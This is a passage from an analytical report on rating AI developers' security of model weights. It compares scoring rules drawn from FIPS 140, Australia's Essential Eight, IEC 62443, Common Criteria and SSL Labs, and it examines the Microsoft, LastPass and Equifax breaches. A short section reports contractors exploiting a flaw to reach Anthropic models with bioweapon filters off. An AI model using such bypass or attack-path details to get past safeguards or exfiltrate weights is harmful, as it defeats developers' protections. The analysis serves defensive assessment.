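Karnofsky said he would push for a clearer policy, but the main table of commitments in Anthropic's July 2026 version doesn't settle the question. It commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections but doesn't mention cloud staff. For models that automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry defend against the strongest plausible attackers who aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Companies inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If Google, which is both a cloud provider and a rival, joined one, its staff would be out of scope under this recommendation, this time explicitly.

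If a developer's security commitment excludes an attacker in advance, being vulnerable to that attacker doesn't break the commitment. But RAND's levels have a fixed list of attackers, which a developer can't shorten. To award SL3, an assessor has to consider insiders and industrial spies at every site with a usable copy of the weights, including sites the developer doesn't own. If a cloud provider won't let the assessor in, the assessor should mark that site "not assessed", because counting the requirements as met would reward the developer for keeping its weights where they can't be inspected.

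### Neglect

Sometimes a developer misses a basic control for no reason other than neglect. Signs of neglect are that the gap has been open for a long time, no one at the company is responsible for closing it, the company has no written decision to accept the risk, and an outsider found the gap first.

A recent lapse at Anthropic shows some of these signs. Citing a company safety report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says that a few contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models was Mythos Preview, so this is probably the incident described earlier. The path stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day,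 and nobody took any weights.

The limit on outgoing data did not help here because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. For the same reason, the lapse is only indirect evidence about weight protection. It shows the company's monitoring missed weeks of misuse on a contractor platform, but the servers that hold the weights may have much better monitoring. The quick response counts in Anthropic's favor.

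Missing a control through neglect should lower the rating at least as much as missing it for any other reason, and it should also make the assessor doubt the developer's other claims. Suppose a developer claims to meet 100 controls and the assessor tests 20 of them at random. If 3 of the 20 don't work, the best guess is that about 12 of the other 80 don't work either. An assessor who finds a neglected control should test more of the rest, including the advanced ones, because a hardware limit that nobody has checked since installation might have the wrong setting.

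A developer can easily present neglect as one of the other causes. It can write a plan after the assessor has found the gap, call a loosely related control an alternative, or declare a site out of scope. A decision that the developer recorded before the assessment, with a named owner and a deadline, is much better evidence than an explanation it wrote afterwards.

### One level, named exceptions or a full profile

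Suppose a developer meets everything up to SL3, apart from tracking copies of an old model and updating laptops promptly. It blocks out-of-date laptops from reaching the weights, has half of the SL4 controls, and runs some models in a cloud provider's data centers that the assessor couldn't visit. The assessor could report this in three ways:

| Form of the rating | What a reader would see |
|---|---|
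| One level | SL1 |
| A level with named exceptions | SL3, except that the developer doesn't track copies of its old model (repair due in January); cloud sites not assessed |
| A full profile | Copies of weights: SL1. Devices: SL3, with an alternative measure for updates. Physical security: SL3. Outgoing data: SL4. Cloud sites: not assessed |

The single level is the easiest rating for a regulator to use and the hardest for a developer to inflate. But it omits every control the developer has above SL1, and a reader would not learn about the cloud sites.

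Named exceptions give more information, but without strict rules any developer could call itself "SL5 with exceptions". A reasonable rule would allow an exception only if the gap gives no opening to the attackers the level is meant to stop, and would require each exception to have an owner and an end date. Under that rule, the middle row of the table is too generous. Copies of the old model could be anywhere, so the assessor should refuse the exception and report SL1 for that model until the developer has searched for them. A newer model trained entirely behind the limit might qualify for SL3, at least at the sites the assessor could visit.

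Anthropic's current policy works a little like a rating with exceptions. When a Risk Report describes a protection, the company has to keep to that description or track noteworthy deviations and disclose them, generally in a later report. It should also try hard to ensure lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. But readers may learn of an exception only months after it began, since the reports appear every three to six months, and Anthropic decides which deviations are worth reporting.

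A full profile suits a customer with a particular worry, such as a government agency that cares mostly about insiders. The industrial security standard IEC 62443 uses similar profiles. They take more effort to read, though, and a busy buyer might average the rows, which would again let strong scores offset weak ones.

Thieves could use either a list of exceptions or a profile to find a developer's weak points. Anthropic removes details of its current protections from the public version of its roadmap for this reason. An assessor could publish the level and the number of exceptions, and give the details in confidence to regulators and serious customers. Anthropic's Risk Reports work in a similar way. The public version must note each redaction, and at least 200 employees see the full text. Outside reviewers would also see nearly all of it, but their review is required only when a heavily redacted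 report covers a model that can automate AI research, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests a review.

The form of the rating also affects what a developer builds first. Suppose this developer has 10 units of money to spend this year. Finding and recording the old copies costs 1 unit, adding half of the missing SL4 controls costs 9, and the first stage of a secure building costs 9. Under a single level, the developer will pay for the search because it raises the rating from SL1 to SL3, provided the assessor accepts the laptop alternative and limits the rating to the sites it could visit. This is the order RAND advises. Spending the other 9 units on SL4 controls or on the building won't raise the rating, so the developer may not spend them on security.

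If the rating allows named exceptions, searching for copies is still the best use of the developer's money, as long as the assessor refuses to excuse the gap. If the assessor excuses it too easily, the developer might leave the copies alone and work toward "SL4 with exceptions", which sounds better to customers. A full profile gives credit for each category, so the developer will spend money on whatever its customers pay attention to, which could be the copies or an impressive new limit on outgoing data that they have read about.

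None of the three gives credit for the building before it opens. For years, a developer that prepares for SL5 as the Task Force recommends would be rated no higher than one that makes no preparations. The Task Force's goal is defined by how soon a developer could reach SL5 after deciding to, and an assessor could report that time next to the rating for current protection. If one developer is at SL2 but could reach SL5 in a year, and another is at SL3 but would need five years, the first would get credit for its preparations and the second for its current protection. A reader worried about theft this month could still see that the second is safer.

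## How do existing standards and ratings combine controls?

The US and Canadian governments rate cryptographic modules by their weakest area. A cryptographic module is a chip, device or program that encrypts data and guards the keys, and a developer that stores its weights encrypted may well keep the key in one. Accredited laboratories test each module in 11 areas against a standard called FIPS 140 and award levels from 1 to 4. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the rule for the overall rating in *CMVP FIPS 140-2 Standards and Documents*:

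Overall level = the lowest level in any area that has levels, provided the module meets every requirement in the other areas

A module with Level 3 in every area except physical security, where it has Level 1, is rated Level 1 overall. This makes sense because all 11 areas protect the same few keys, and a thief holding the device can choose which area to attack.

The certificate also lists the separate area ratings, and NIST warns that the overall rating is not necessarily the most important one. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, which describes the current version of the standard, mentions modules used in guarded facilities, offices, removable media and completely unprotected locations. A buyer who plans to lock the module in a guarded room may not mind a weak casing but will care a lot about who can log in. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) includes both physical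 security and authentication among its 11 areas, so this buyer can check the rating for authentication instead of relying on the overall level.

### Australia's eight strategies

Australia uses the same rule for whole organizations. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence and cybersecurity agency, recommends the Essential Eight, a set of strategies for protecting office networks. The strategies are patching applications, patching operating systems, using multifactor authentication, limiting administrators' privileges, letting only approved programs run, restricting Microsoft Office macros (small programs inside documents), disabling risky features in browsers and similar software, and keeping backups.

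Each strategy gets a maturity level from 0 to 3. Like RAND's levels, these depend on the attacks an organization should withstand, from widely available tools at Level 1 to methods adapted to the victim at Level 3. But ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) advises organizations to think about methods of attack rather than types of attacker, because a skilled group may use basic methods against one target and advanced ones against another.

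ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) explains that the overall Essential Eight level is that of the least mature strategy. A strategy reaches a level only if the assessor finds that every control at that level is effective or has been replaced by an effective alternative. The result is the same as applying the strict level to one long list of controls. Level 1 alone has 48 controls, although two of them appear under both patching strategies.

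According to its *Essential Eight Maturity Model FAQ* (2021), ASD adopted this approach in July 2021 because organizations had been implementing the strategies one by one, and some had spent their resources on taking a few to a high level while neglecting others. ASD argues that reaching the same level across all eight strategies is safer because they complement each other and cover different threats. ASD bases this on its experience, and the FAQ doesn't give breach figures to support it.

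An organization may still adopt a higher level's controls early where that saves money. ASD gives the example of an organization that needs physical password tokens for Level 2 but would have to replace them with security keys for Level 3. It can buy the security keys straight away, and assessors shouldn't penalize it for exceeding the level. RAND makes an exception for controls with long lead times for similar reasons.

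### How the rule worked in practice

The Essential Eight is an unusually good test of the weakest-link rule because Australia's federal government has published several years of results. The figures below show the share of federal bodies at Level 2 or higher. Departments and similar bodies must reach Level 2, while government companies and corporations are only encouraged to take part in the survey.

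| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (all eight strategies) | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Multifactor authentication | 54% | 23% | 34% |
| Approved programs only | 57% | 36% | 48% |
| Backups | 70% | 59% | 67% |
| Office macros | 64% | 68% | 81% |

In 2025, multifactor authentication had the lowest share of bodies at Level 2 among the eight strategies, and Office macros had the highest. Overall, 22% of bodies reached Level 2 in all eight. The shares for the separate strategies add up to about 4.4, so the average body reached Level 2 in 4.4 of the eight. Without the 22% that passed, the average is about 3.4. The bodies that fell short therefore missed four or five strategies on average, which suggests that the 22% figure isn't mainly the result of good organizations failing over one slip, though some may have missed just one strategy. A single control could also have been enough to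 fail a strategy, and the published figures don't show how often that happened.

The results are mostly self-reported. ASD received answers from 180 bodies, and its own experts carried out seven full maturity assessments that year. If some bodies overrated themselves, the true overall share is below 22%.

The fall from 25% to 15% happened mainly because ASD tightened the requirements in November 2023, rather than because security got worse. For example, ASD stopped accepting security questions as a second way to prove identity. Many bodies then lost Level 2 in multifactor authentication and so lost it overall. If an organization had Level 2 in all eight strategies and the new requirements put it at Level 1 in one, its average would fall by an eighth of a level, but its minimum would fall by a whole level.

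Organizations complained about this for years. In iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, ASD's Chris Horlyck confirms that the changes made some of them appear to go backward when their security hadn't gotten worse. But attackers had improved, and a level defined by the attacks it should stop ought to become harder to reach as attackers improve. RAND's lists would have the same problem if experts updated them every year or two. An assessor could avoid some confusion by stating which edition of the list a rating uses and, in the year of a change, giving the result under both the old and new editions.

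### Alternative measures and accepted risks

An Australian organization can keep its level without meeting every control. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts "compensating controls" if each protects as well as the control it replaces, so they are alternative measures.

ASD's *Essential Eight assessment process guide* (2022) gives two cases that show when an organization can miss a control and still keep its maturity level. In the first, an organization has a low-risk server that it can't patch. It assigns someone to own the risk, adds strong alternative measures and plans to shut the server down within two months, so the assessor lets it keep its level. In the second, an organization has a cloud service without multifactor authentication and decides that turning it on isn't worth the effort or the complaints from users. The assessor denies it the level because it simply accepts the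 risk.

ASD says an exception should need formal approval that lasts no longer than a year. Insurance against an attack doesn't count as an alternative control, and an organization that relies on it to leave out a whole strategy drops to Level 0 overall. Assessors mark a control "no visibility" when they can't see enough of it. This also keeps the organization from reaching the level, because a strategy passes only when its controls are effective or have an effective alternative. Under the same rule for model weights, a developer couldn't claim a level for cloud sites that the assessor couldn't inspect.

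The guide also ranks evidence. The best is a simulated test, such as trying to run an unapproved program to see whether the system stops it. Looking at the system's settings directly is good evidence, a screenshot of them is fair, and a written policy or a statement in an interview is poor. If most of the marks rest on policies, the rating is unreliable even when the assessor combines the marks correctly.

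Queensland Government's *Essential Eight guideline* (2024) relaxes ASD's rule, citing the model's "lack of flexibility". It lets state agencies formally accept the risk of a missing control after a risk assessment. In its example, an agency installs urgent patches within 48 hours on 95% of its applications, and its security chief accepts the risk for the remaining 5%. The guideline advises agencies to record accepted gaps as "not applicable".

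That label is misleading, because the same guideline defines "not applicable" to mean that the control does not apply to the system, and patching clearly applies to the unpatched 5%. From the marks alone, a reader couldn't tell an agency that has no such applications from one that has them and leaves them unpatched. Queensland's approach would be easier to defend if the mark were "unmet, risk accepted". The guideline is more careful with partial substitutes. If a measure helps but doesn't achieve the purpose of the missing control, Queensland calls it a "mitigating control" and doesn't count it toward compliance.

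Whether a gap of 5% is harmless depends on which applications it contains. ASD tolerates small gaps in another of its measures. It scans the government's internet-facing systems and counts a body as having effective email security if at least 90% of the body's infrastructure does. In May 2025, 85% of the government's email domains had the recommended protection, but only 52% of bodies met the 90% threshold. Such a threshold is useful for tracking progress across a government, but it would be dangerous to apply one to copies of model weights, because a thief needs to steal only one copy.

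ASD plans to replace the Essential Eight with a new "Essentials" series that would give organizations more flexibility. ASD (2026) opened a consultation on the series on June 15, and Horlyck told iTnews that he expects ASD to retire the Essential Eight in about two years. The series will have separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and cloud services, and will put more emphasis on defense in depth and on protecting an organization's most valuable assets. It will also keep controls added in response to new threats separate from a fixed ladder of levels. Horlyck's main reason for the change is that ASD designed the old model before most organizations used cloud services. The replacement is therefore weak evidence against weakest-link scoring, but it shows how hard it is to keep one ladder suitable for every kind of system.

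### Profiles, pluses and caps

IEC 62443, the international standard for industrial control systems, sorts requirements into seven groups: identifying users, controlling what they can do, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricting data flows, responding to events, and keeping the system available. Each group has its own level from 0 to 4. The standard reports these levels as a vector, a list of seven numbers in a fixed order, instead of combining them into a single overall level.

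The operator sets a target for each group and then compares it with what the system achieves. A chemical plant might set a high target for availability and a low one for confidentiality, while an AI developer worried about theft would do the reverse. The developer's target might be {3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 3, 1}, where the fifth number is for restrictions on data flows and the last is for availability. A system that achieved {3, 3, 3, 4, 2, 3, 4} would fall short because its restrictions on data flows are too weak, and its high availability wouldn't make up for that. This is still weakest-link scoring, but each group is measured against its own target.

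The standard also lets an operator divide a site into zones with different targets. An AI developer could put office laptops and weight servers in separate zones, so that a missing screen lock on a laptop would not lower the servers' rating. The assessor would then have to check the connections between the zones as carefully as the zones themselves.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, rates a product by the complete package of requirements it meets and notes anything beyond that package. The packages are seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which specify how thoroughly an evaluator examined the product. If a maker adds requirements to EAL4 or replaces some with stricter ones, the rating becomes "EAL4 augmented", or EAL4+ in advertisements. Many smart card chips have such a rating, often with tougher testing against skilled attackers than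 EAL4 requires.

Common Criteria lets a product claim an evaluation assurance level (EAL) plus extra requirements, written as EAL4+, for example, but not a level minus one of its requirements. Under the same rule, an AI developer could claim "SL2, plus hardware limits on outgoing data", but not "SL3, except for tracking copies". Readers have to look up what the plus stands for, since a minor addition and a major one both produce EAL4+. And because EALs measure the depth of the evaluation, an EAL5 product isn't necessarily harder to break into than an EAL4 product. Ratings of weight protection could likewise confuse how strong the controls are with how well the assessor checked them.

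SSL Labs, a free service that tests how well websites encrypt their connections, combines a weighted sum with caps. The protocols that a server accepts count for 30% of its score, the exchange of keys for 30% and the strength of the encryption for 40%. A total of at least 80 out of 100 earns an A. A server that scores 95, 90 and 90 gets:

0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.4 × 90 = 91.5

The server's scores would therefore earn it an A. But since 2020, SSL Labs has capped the grade at B if the server still accepts TLS 1.0, an outdated protocol. It gives an F if the server has Heartbleed, a software bug from 2014 that lets strangers read parts of a server's memory. The three scores don't reflect Heartbleed, because a server can use modern protocols, long keys and strong encryption and still run the faulty software. SSL Labs needed a separate rule because changing how much each score counts wouldn't have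 fixed this.

Caps suit SSL Labs because it can test for each flaw from outside in minutes, and specialists broadly agree on how serious most of them are. With weight protection, by contrast, an assessor would need inside access to find an untracked copy of the weights, and RAND's experts disagreed about which controls matter most.

### One developer under four rules

The example developer from the previous section had SL1 for tracking copies, SL3 for devices and physical security, and SL4 for limits on outgoing data. The table shows its rating under each approach, and how the rating would change if it improved its copy tracking or let its limits on outgoing data weaken. The capped score is the average of the four levels, capped at 2 while copy tracking is below SL2. The average treats the steps between levels as equal, which they may not be.

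| Approach | Today | Copy tracking raised to SL3 | Data limits fall to SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum (FIPS 140, Essential Eight) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vector (IEC 62443) | {1, 3, 3, 4} | {3, 3, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 3, 3} |
| Level plus additions (Common Criteria) | SL1, plus higher controls in three areas | SL3, plus SL4 data limits | SL1, plus higher controls in three areas |
| Capped average (SSL Labs) | 2 | 3.25 | 2 |

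Under all four approaches, the developer's rating improves if it tracks its copies. When the data limits get worse, the minimum and the capped average stay the same, and the level with additions changes only if the report specifies the additions. The vector always shows the change. This matters to a customer because the data limits may be what protects any copies the developer knows about.

The vector can support a decision only when compared with a target, though. If the target is SL3 in every area, the developer fails in one. If the target is SL4 for outgoing data and SL3 elsewhere, the developer fails in one area today and would fail in two if the limits weakened.

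### Ratings of AI companies

The best-known public ratings of AI developers use averages. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The July edition has 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each company in the domains they knew about, and they could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0 and an F is 0), averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domains.

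These averages can easily hide a severe gap. Anthropic received the highest overall score, 2.66 or a C+, despite a D+ for existential safety, which covers preparations for keeping control of extremely capable AI. An F in that domain would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.3, and the grade would still have been a C+.

One expert who noticed a serious problem couldn't change the overall score much either. Suppose four experts give a company a B (3.0) in some domain and a fifth gives it an F because of one dangerous gap. The domain average falls to 2.4, and the overall score falls by 0.1.

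If the index used the minimum instead, each company's overall grade would be its grade for existential safety, which is its lowest or tied for lowest. Anthropic and OpenAI would both get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The other five domains would no longer affect any company's grade, and Meta, which is fourth by the average, would get the same grade as Mistral, which is last. An average is a reasonable choice for an index meant to compare companies and encourage improvement in many areas, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a thief could take a company's weights.

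The index barely measures weight protection. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how companies protect their weights because they rarely disclose it. The experts grade the companies' published safety frameworks, and one of the four indicators in that domain, risk treatment, includes plans for containment. If the experts counted all indicators equally, risk treatment would make up a quarter of that domain, or about 4% of the total score, and containment would be only part of that. A company with untracked copies of its weights would lose no points for them unless the problem became public.

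The institute took the indicators for this domain from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of the companies' frameworks and updated them in July 2026. SaferAI grades how a framework identifies, analyzes and treats risks and how it governs the whole process, then combines the grades into a weighted percentage. Protection of model weights falls mainly under containment, one part of risk treatment. If the four parts counted equally and containment were a third of risk treatment, a company with no containment plans could still score 92%.

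SaferAI's ratings also concern what a company has published about its plans. A developer could score well for a clear promise to reach SL4 while still being at SL2 in practice. ASD ranks a written policy as poor evidence that a control works. SaferAI's ratings are about frameworks, so this isn't a fault in them, but a customer shouldn't read them as ratings of security.

AI Lab Watch, a website by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, is closer to the subject. It scores companies on what they do, and one of its categories is preparation for extreme security. But it too combines the categories in a weighted average, so a company can offset poor security with, say, good safety research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Stein-Perlman had last updated the site in September 2025, so the scores predate the events of 2026.

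None of the three ratings has a veto or cap like those SSL Labs uses. Adding one for weight protection would currently be hard because the raters rely largely on public information, and the index also relies on a survey that only five of the nine companies returned. A cap that applied whenever evidence was missing would affect nearly every company, while one that applied only to known failures would penalize the companies that disclose the most.

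### What do the EU code and state laws require?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers weight protection but doesn't score it. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter sets a security goal by naming the attackers its security should stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. An appendix lists security measures and the objectives they serve.

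Under the code, a company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but it cannot make up for missing one objective by doing well on another. In effect, the company passes only if it meets every objective, which makes this a weakest-link rule with a single level. The list of objectives is much shorter than a list of controls, so a trivial omission is less likely to decide the result.

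It is hard to judge whether an alternative achieves the objective. The company judges this first, and the European Commission's AI Office can question its decision. ASD's two examples show what such a judgment might look like, but the first involved a low-risk server due to be shut down in two months. Deciding whether a new kind of data limit achieves the same objective as a listed control would take much more testing. The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since protecting the weaker model's weights would achieve little.

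American state laws leave the choice of rule more open. The Future of Life Institute names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the main ones. It gave its experts the relevant provisions as background, not as a grading scale. California requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and use third parties to assess risks. California doesn't set security levels or a formula for combining findings.

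Making an outside audit compulsory would not settle how to score a developer's protections either. If an auditor only has to check whether a developer followed its own framework, the result depends largely on what the developer promised. An auditor who finds that a developer kept 19 of 20 commitments could accurately report either that it "substantially complied" or that it failed. A reader would need to know whether the broken commitment was about staff training or about who can copy the weights. Lawmakers who don't want to choose a scoring rule could at least require auditors to list each broken commitment and its likely effect on the risk of theft.

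### Does an AI company resemble a cryptographic module?

FIPS 140 applies its minimum to a cryptographic module, which is small and clearly bounded. A laboratory can test the module in 11 areas and certify that version, and buyers get the same device that the laboratory tested. But an AI company hires staff, changes suppliers, opens data centers and trains new models every few months, so a certificate for the whole company could be out of date within weeks.

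The Essential Eight shows that scoring by the minimum can also work for an entire organization, or at least that a government can use it for years. But ASD limited what the score covers. Most of the eight strategies concern computer settings, many of which an assessor can check across a network with automatic tools. ASD calls the eight a minimum set of preventive measures and says that even Level 3 won't stop an attacker who invests enough time, money and effort. RAND's higher levels are meant for that attacker, and they involve risks that automatic tools can't check, such as whether an administrator would accept a bribe.

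The two schemes also have few top-level scores (11 areas and eight strategies), so a reader can easily see which one is lowering the rating. RAND's nine categories of attack would be similarly manageable. There would still be many controls underneath (Level 1 of the Essential Eight has 48), and grouping them doesn't make a single wrong mark any less likely. ASD deals with that mainly by accepting alternative measures and managed exceptions. A weakest-link rating for AI developers would need something similar.

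Part of an AI company resembles a cryptographic module. The servers that hold a model's weights, the devices that hold the keys and the few connections in and out could form a zone of the kind IEC 62443 uses. An assessor could test that zone thoroughly and rate it by its weakest area, much as a laboratory rates a module. The certificate would name the model and the sites, and would lapse when the developer made major changes. The assessment would have to cover staff with access to the zone, because they can carry data across its boundary.

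A rating like this is reliable only if the zone's boundary takes in every copy of the weights. When ASD scanned government websites in 2025, the share of servers with effective encryption had fallen by 3 percentage points in a year, mostly because ASD had become better at finding servers and many of the newly found ones had inadequate encryption. An assessor who certified only the weight servers on a developer's own list would similarly miss any unlisted ones, so the assessor has to search for unlisted copies before giving a rating.

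## What do real breaches and breach statistics show?

In three large breaches that public bodies later investigated, several controls had to fail on the same attack path for the attackers to get everything they took. In two of the three, one more working control would probably have stopped that attack. The attackers were after email, customer backups and credit records rather than model weights, but as in a theft of weights, they only needed to copy files.

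### Microsoft's stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers read email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, through Microsoft's cloud service. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, attributes the intrusion to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group had a copy of a Microsoft signing key, a secret used to sign the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. With the key, it could forge tokens and open other people's mailboxes without a password.

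These are the main failures in order, with what would probably have happened if each control had worked:

| What failed | If it had worked |
|---|---|
| Microsoft let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a laptop that the group had already compromised | The group might not have entered Microsoft's network in 2021, but nobody has shown that it got the key this way |
| Microsoft didn't keep the key secret | The group could not have forged tokens |
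| Microsoft didn't retire the key, which dated from 2016, in March 2021 as planned | The key would not have been valid in 2023 |
| Microsoft's software accepted a key for consumer accounts as proof of identity for business accounts | The group could not have read any organization's business email |
| Microsoft had no way to recognize forged tokens | Microsoft would probably have stopped or noticed the attack itself |

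Retiring the key is the clearest example of a single control that would have been enough to prevent the breach. Microsoft used to replace its consumer keys by hand, but it stopped replacing them in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Its system for business accounts already replaced keys automatically, so an assessor who looked only at that system would have marked the control as met.

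But retiring the key would have stopped this method without stopping the attacker. When Microsoft canceled the key, it almost immediately saw the group try to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords).

The case is less reassuring for an AI developer than the table suggests. The table's last three controls limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Model weights don't expire, and a developer can't cancel a stolen copy, so only the controls that prevent theft have a close equivalent for weights. Investigators know least about those controls. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but nine months after discovering the intrusion it still didn't know. In September 2023 it named a probable cause, a file saved when a system crashed, but later admitted it had found no such file containing the key. It also lacked the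 logs to establish when the theft happened.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers dealt with the same threat in different ways. Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so it can recognize one it didn't issue. Amazon's system derives narrow signing keys, and each signed request can authorize only one specific action. The Board recommends a list of such practices "or their equivalents", much as the Essential Eight accepts alternative measures. A provider whose design made a stolen key far less useful could still lose points on a checklist that covered only how often keys are replaced.

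### Three secrets at LastPass

LastPass sells a password manager, which stores a customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. In 2022 an attacker copied a backup containing data on about 1.6 million of its British customers. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the company £1.2 million, and the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) reconstructs the attack.

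LastPass had protected the backup quite carefully. A thief needed a storage key, which LastPass kept in encrypted form with its source code, a second key to decrypt the first, and an access key for the Amazon account that held the backup. Only four senior employees had the decryption key, which they kept in their own LastPass vaults. The attack went as follows:

1. An attacker compromised a developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 collections of source code, including the encrypted storage key.
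2. LastPass noticed and replaced many credentials, but it left the storage key in use because it thought the decryption key was safe.
3. One of the four senior employees used a home computer to open the work vault. The computer ran a version of Plex, a media streaming program, with a known serious flaw. The attacker used the flaw to install software that recorded what the employee typed.
4. The employee had linked a personal LastPass account to the work account, so one master password opened both.
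5. The attacker got past the second login step with a stolen cookie, a small file that marked the device as trusted.
6. The work vault contained both the decryption key and the access key.
7. The attacker copied data from the backup between August 19 and September 22. An alert on October 15 took 18 days to reach the security team, partly because the mailing list for such alerts included only one LastPass employee.

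The ICO refers to a single attacker but notes that several could have been involved.

The three secrets provided only two layers of protection, because one vault held two of them. An assessor who just counted the secrets would have overrated the system, but could have found the overlap by asking where each employee kept them.

It's harder to name one control that would certainly have stopped this attack. The ICO concludes that barring senior staff from opening work vaults on personal devices would have greatly reduced the risk but not removed it, since the first laptop belonged to the company. Separate master passwords would have forced the attacker to stay undetected until the employee next opened the work account. Replacing the storage key in mid-August might have done more, because the attacker would have had to break into the source code again to get the new one.

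The encryption of passwords in customers' vaults did hold. LastPass encrypts them with a key derived from the customer's master password, which it never receives. The ICO saw no evidence that the attacker had read the passwords, although LastPass warned that the attacker might guess weak master passwords. The website addresses in the vaults were not encrypted in this way. An AI developer can protect a backup of its weights similarly, by keeping the key where a thief who copies the backup can't reach it. It can't protect a running model in quite the same way, because the machines running the model have to decrypt the weights to use them.

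A sum of controls would probably have given LastPass a good score. Employees needed a company laptop and a second login step to reach the internal network, and LastPass could remotely erase company data from employees' devices. The ICO found LastPass's security inadequate from December 2021 to December 2024, and for at least part of that period the company held a certificate under ISO 27001, a widely used security standard that covers employees' devices. A company can therefore be certified and still have serious weaknesses in the area the certificate covers, though the ICO's notice doesn't establish that LastPass already had the certificate at the time of the breach in August 2022.

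### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax collects financial data on consumers and sells credit reports. In 2017 attackers copied its data on about 148 million Americans, nearly half the population, according to *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also described the breach in *Data Protection* (2018), but its auditors relied on Equifax's own account and didn't check it independently.

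The attackers got into Equifax through a website where consumers could dispute errors in their credit reports. The site ran software with a flaw that the US government had publicly warned about on March 8, 2017. Two days later, somebody scanned Equifax's systems for the flaw and found it. The theft of data began on May 13 and lasted about 76 days.

| What failed | If it had worked |
|---|---|
| Equifax sent the warning to an outdated mailing list, and a scan a week later missed the vulnerable website | Equifax would have fixed the flaw before the theft began |
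| An expired digital certificate stopped a device from inspecting encrypted traffic | Equifax would probably have noticed the theft much earlier |
| Equifax didn't separate its databases from one another | The attackers would probably have reached only the 3 databases behind the website |
| Equifax stored usernames and passwords unencrypted | The attackers would have had more trouble reaching the other 48 databases |
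| Equifax didn't limit how often a user could query a database | The attackers could not have run about 9,000 queries so easily |

Fixing the flaw would have closed the route the attackers used. The evidence for the inspection device is unusually good, because Equifax's records show what happened when it started working again. An administrator renewed its certificate on July 29, the device resumed inspecting traffic, and the administrator recognized signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day. This doesn't prove that Equifax would have caught the attackers in May, because they might have hidden their traffic better if the device had been working all along.

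An assessor who asked whether Equifax inspected its network traffic could easily have marked that control as met, because the company had installed a device for it. But the device had not worked properly for a long time. GAO reports that its certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The committee's summary, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), gives 19 months.

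Equifax's software updates could also have looked good on average, because the company was installing the update elsewhere while the vulnerable website went without it. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes the committee's finding that the flaw left Equifax's systems at risk for 145 days. Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018) reports that a 2015 audit had already found problems with the company's update process.

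Equifax's expired certificates show the difficulty with both scoring rules. According to the House Oversight Committee, the company had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business. One of the expired certificates helped to hide the theft. An average would have deducted about the same for every certificate. A strict rule would have failed Equifax for any one of them, including those that made no difference to this attack. An assessor would have needed to know which certificate was used to monitor a website with a route to so much data to pick out the dangerous one in advance.

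### Why investigators find so many failures

An attack on a layered system succeeds only if several controls fail, so investigators of a successful attack will always find several failures. The long lists of failures at Microsoft, LastPass and Equifax therefore don't show that breaches in general require that many failures. At a company with one layer of protection, investigators would have found one failure and might have written a much shorter report.

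Hindsight also makes the missing controls look more obvious than they were. The House Oversight Committee calls the Equifax breach "entirely preventable", which is true in that Equifax could have installed the update. But a large company has thousands of possible gaps, and Equifax's staff couldn't have known in March which one attackers would use in May. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly avoids this problem by comparing Microsoft with other large cloud providers, which had controls that Microsoft lacked. It didn't investigate those providers as closely, so they may have had gaps that no attacker has used yet.

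The failures may still have had common causes. The Cyber Safety Review Board blames a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave security too low a priority, and the committee's staff, quoted by IT World Canada, similarly describe complacency at Equifax. At Equifax and LastPass, a warning went to a badly maintained mailing list. If poor management causes many controls to fail together, the number of unmet controls is a useful warning sign, though it doesn't show whether the gaps lie on the same attack path.

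### Do breach statistics favor counting controls?

Statistics can correct part of the problem with case studies, because they can include companies that nobody has breached. An insurer, for example, can compare its customers' answers about their controls with the claims they later make. If customers with more controls make fewer claims, that seems to support aggregate scoring, though mainly for the kind of attacker who causes most claims.

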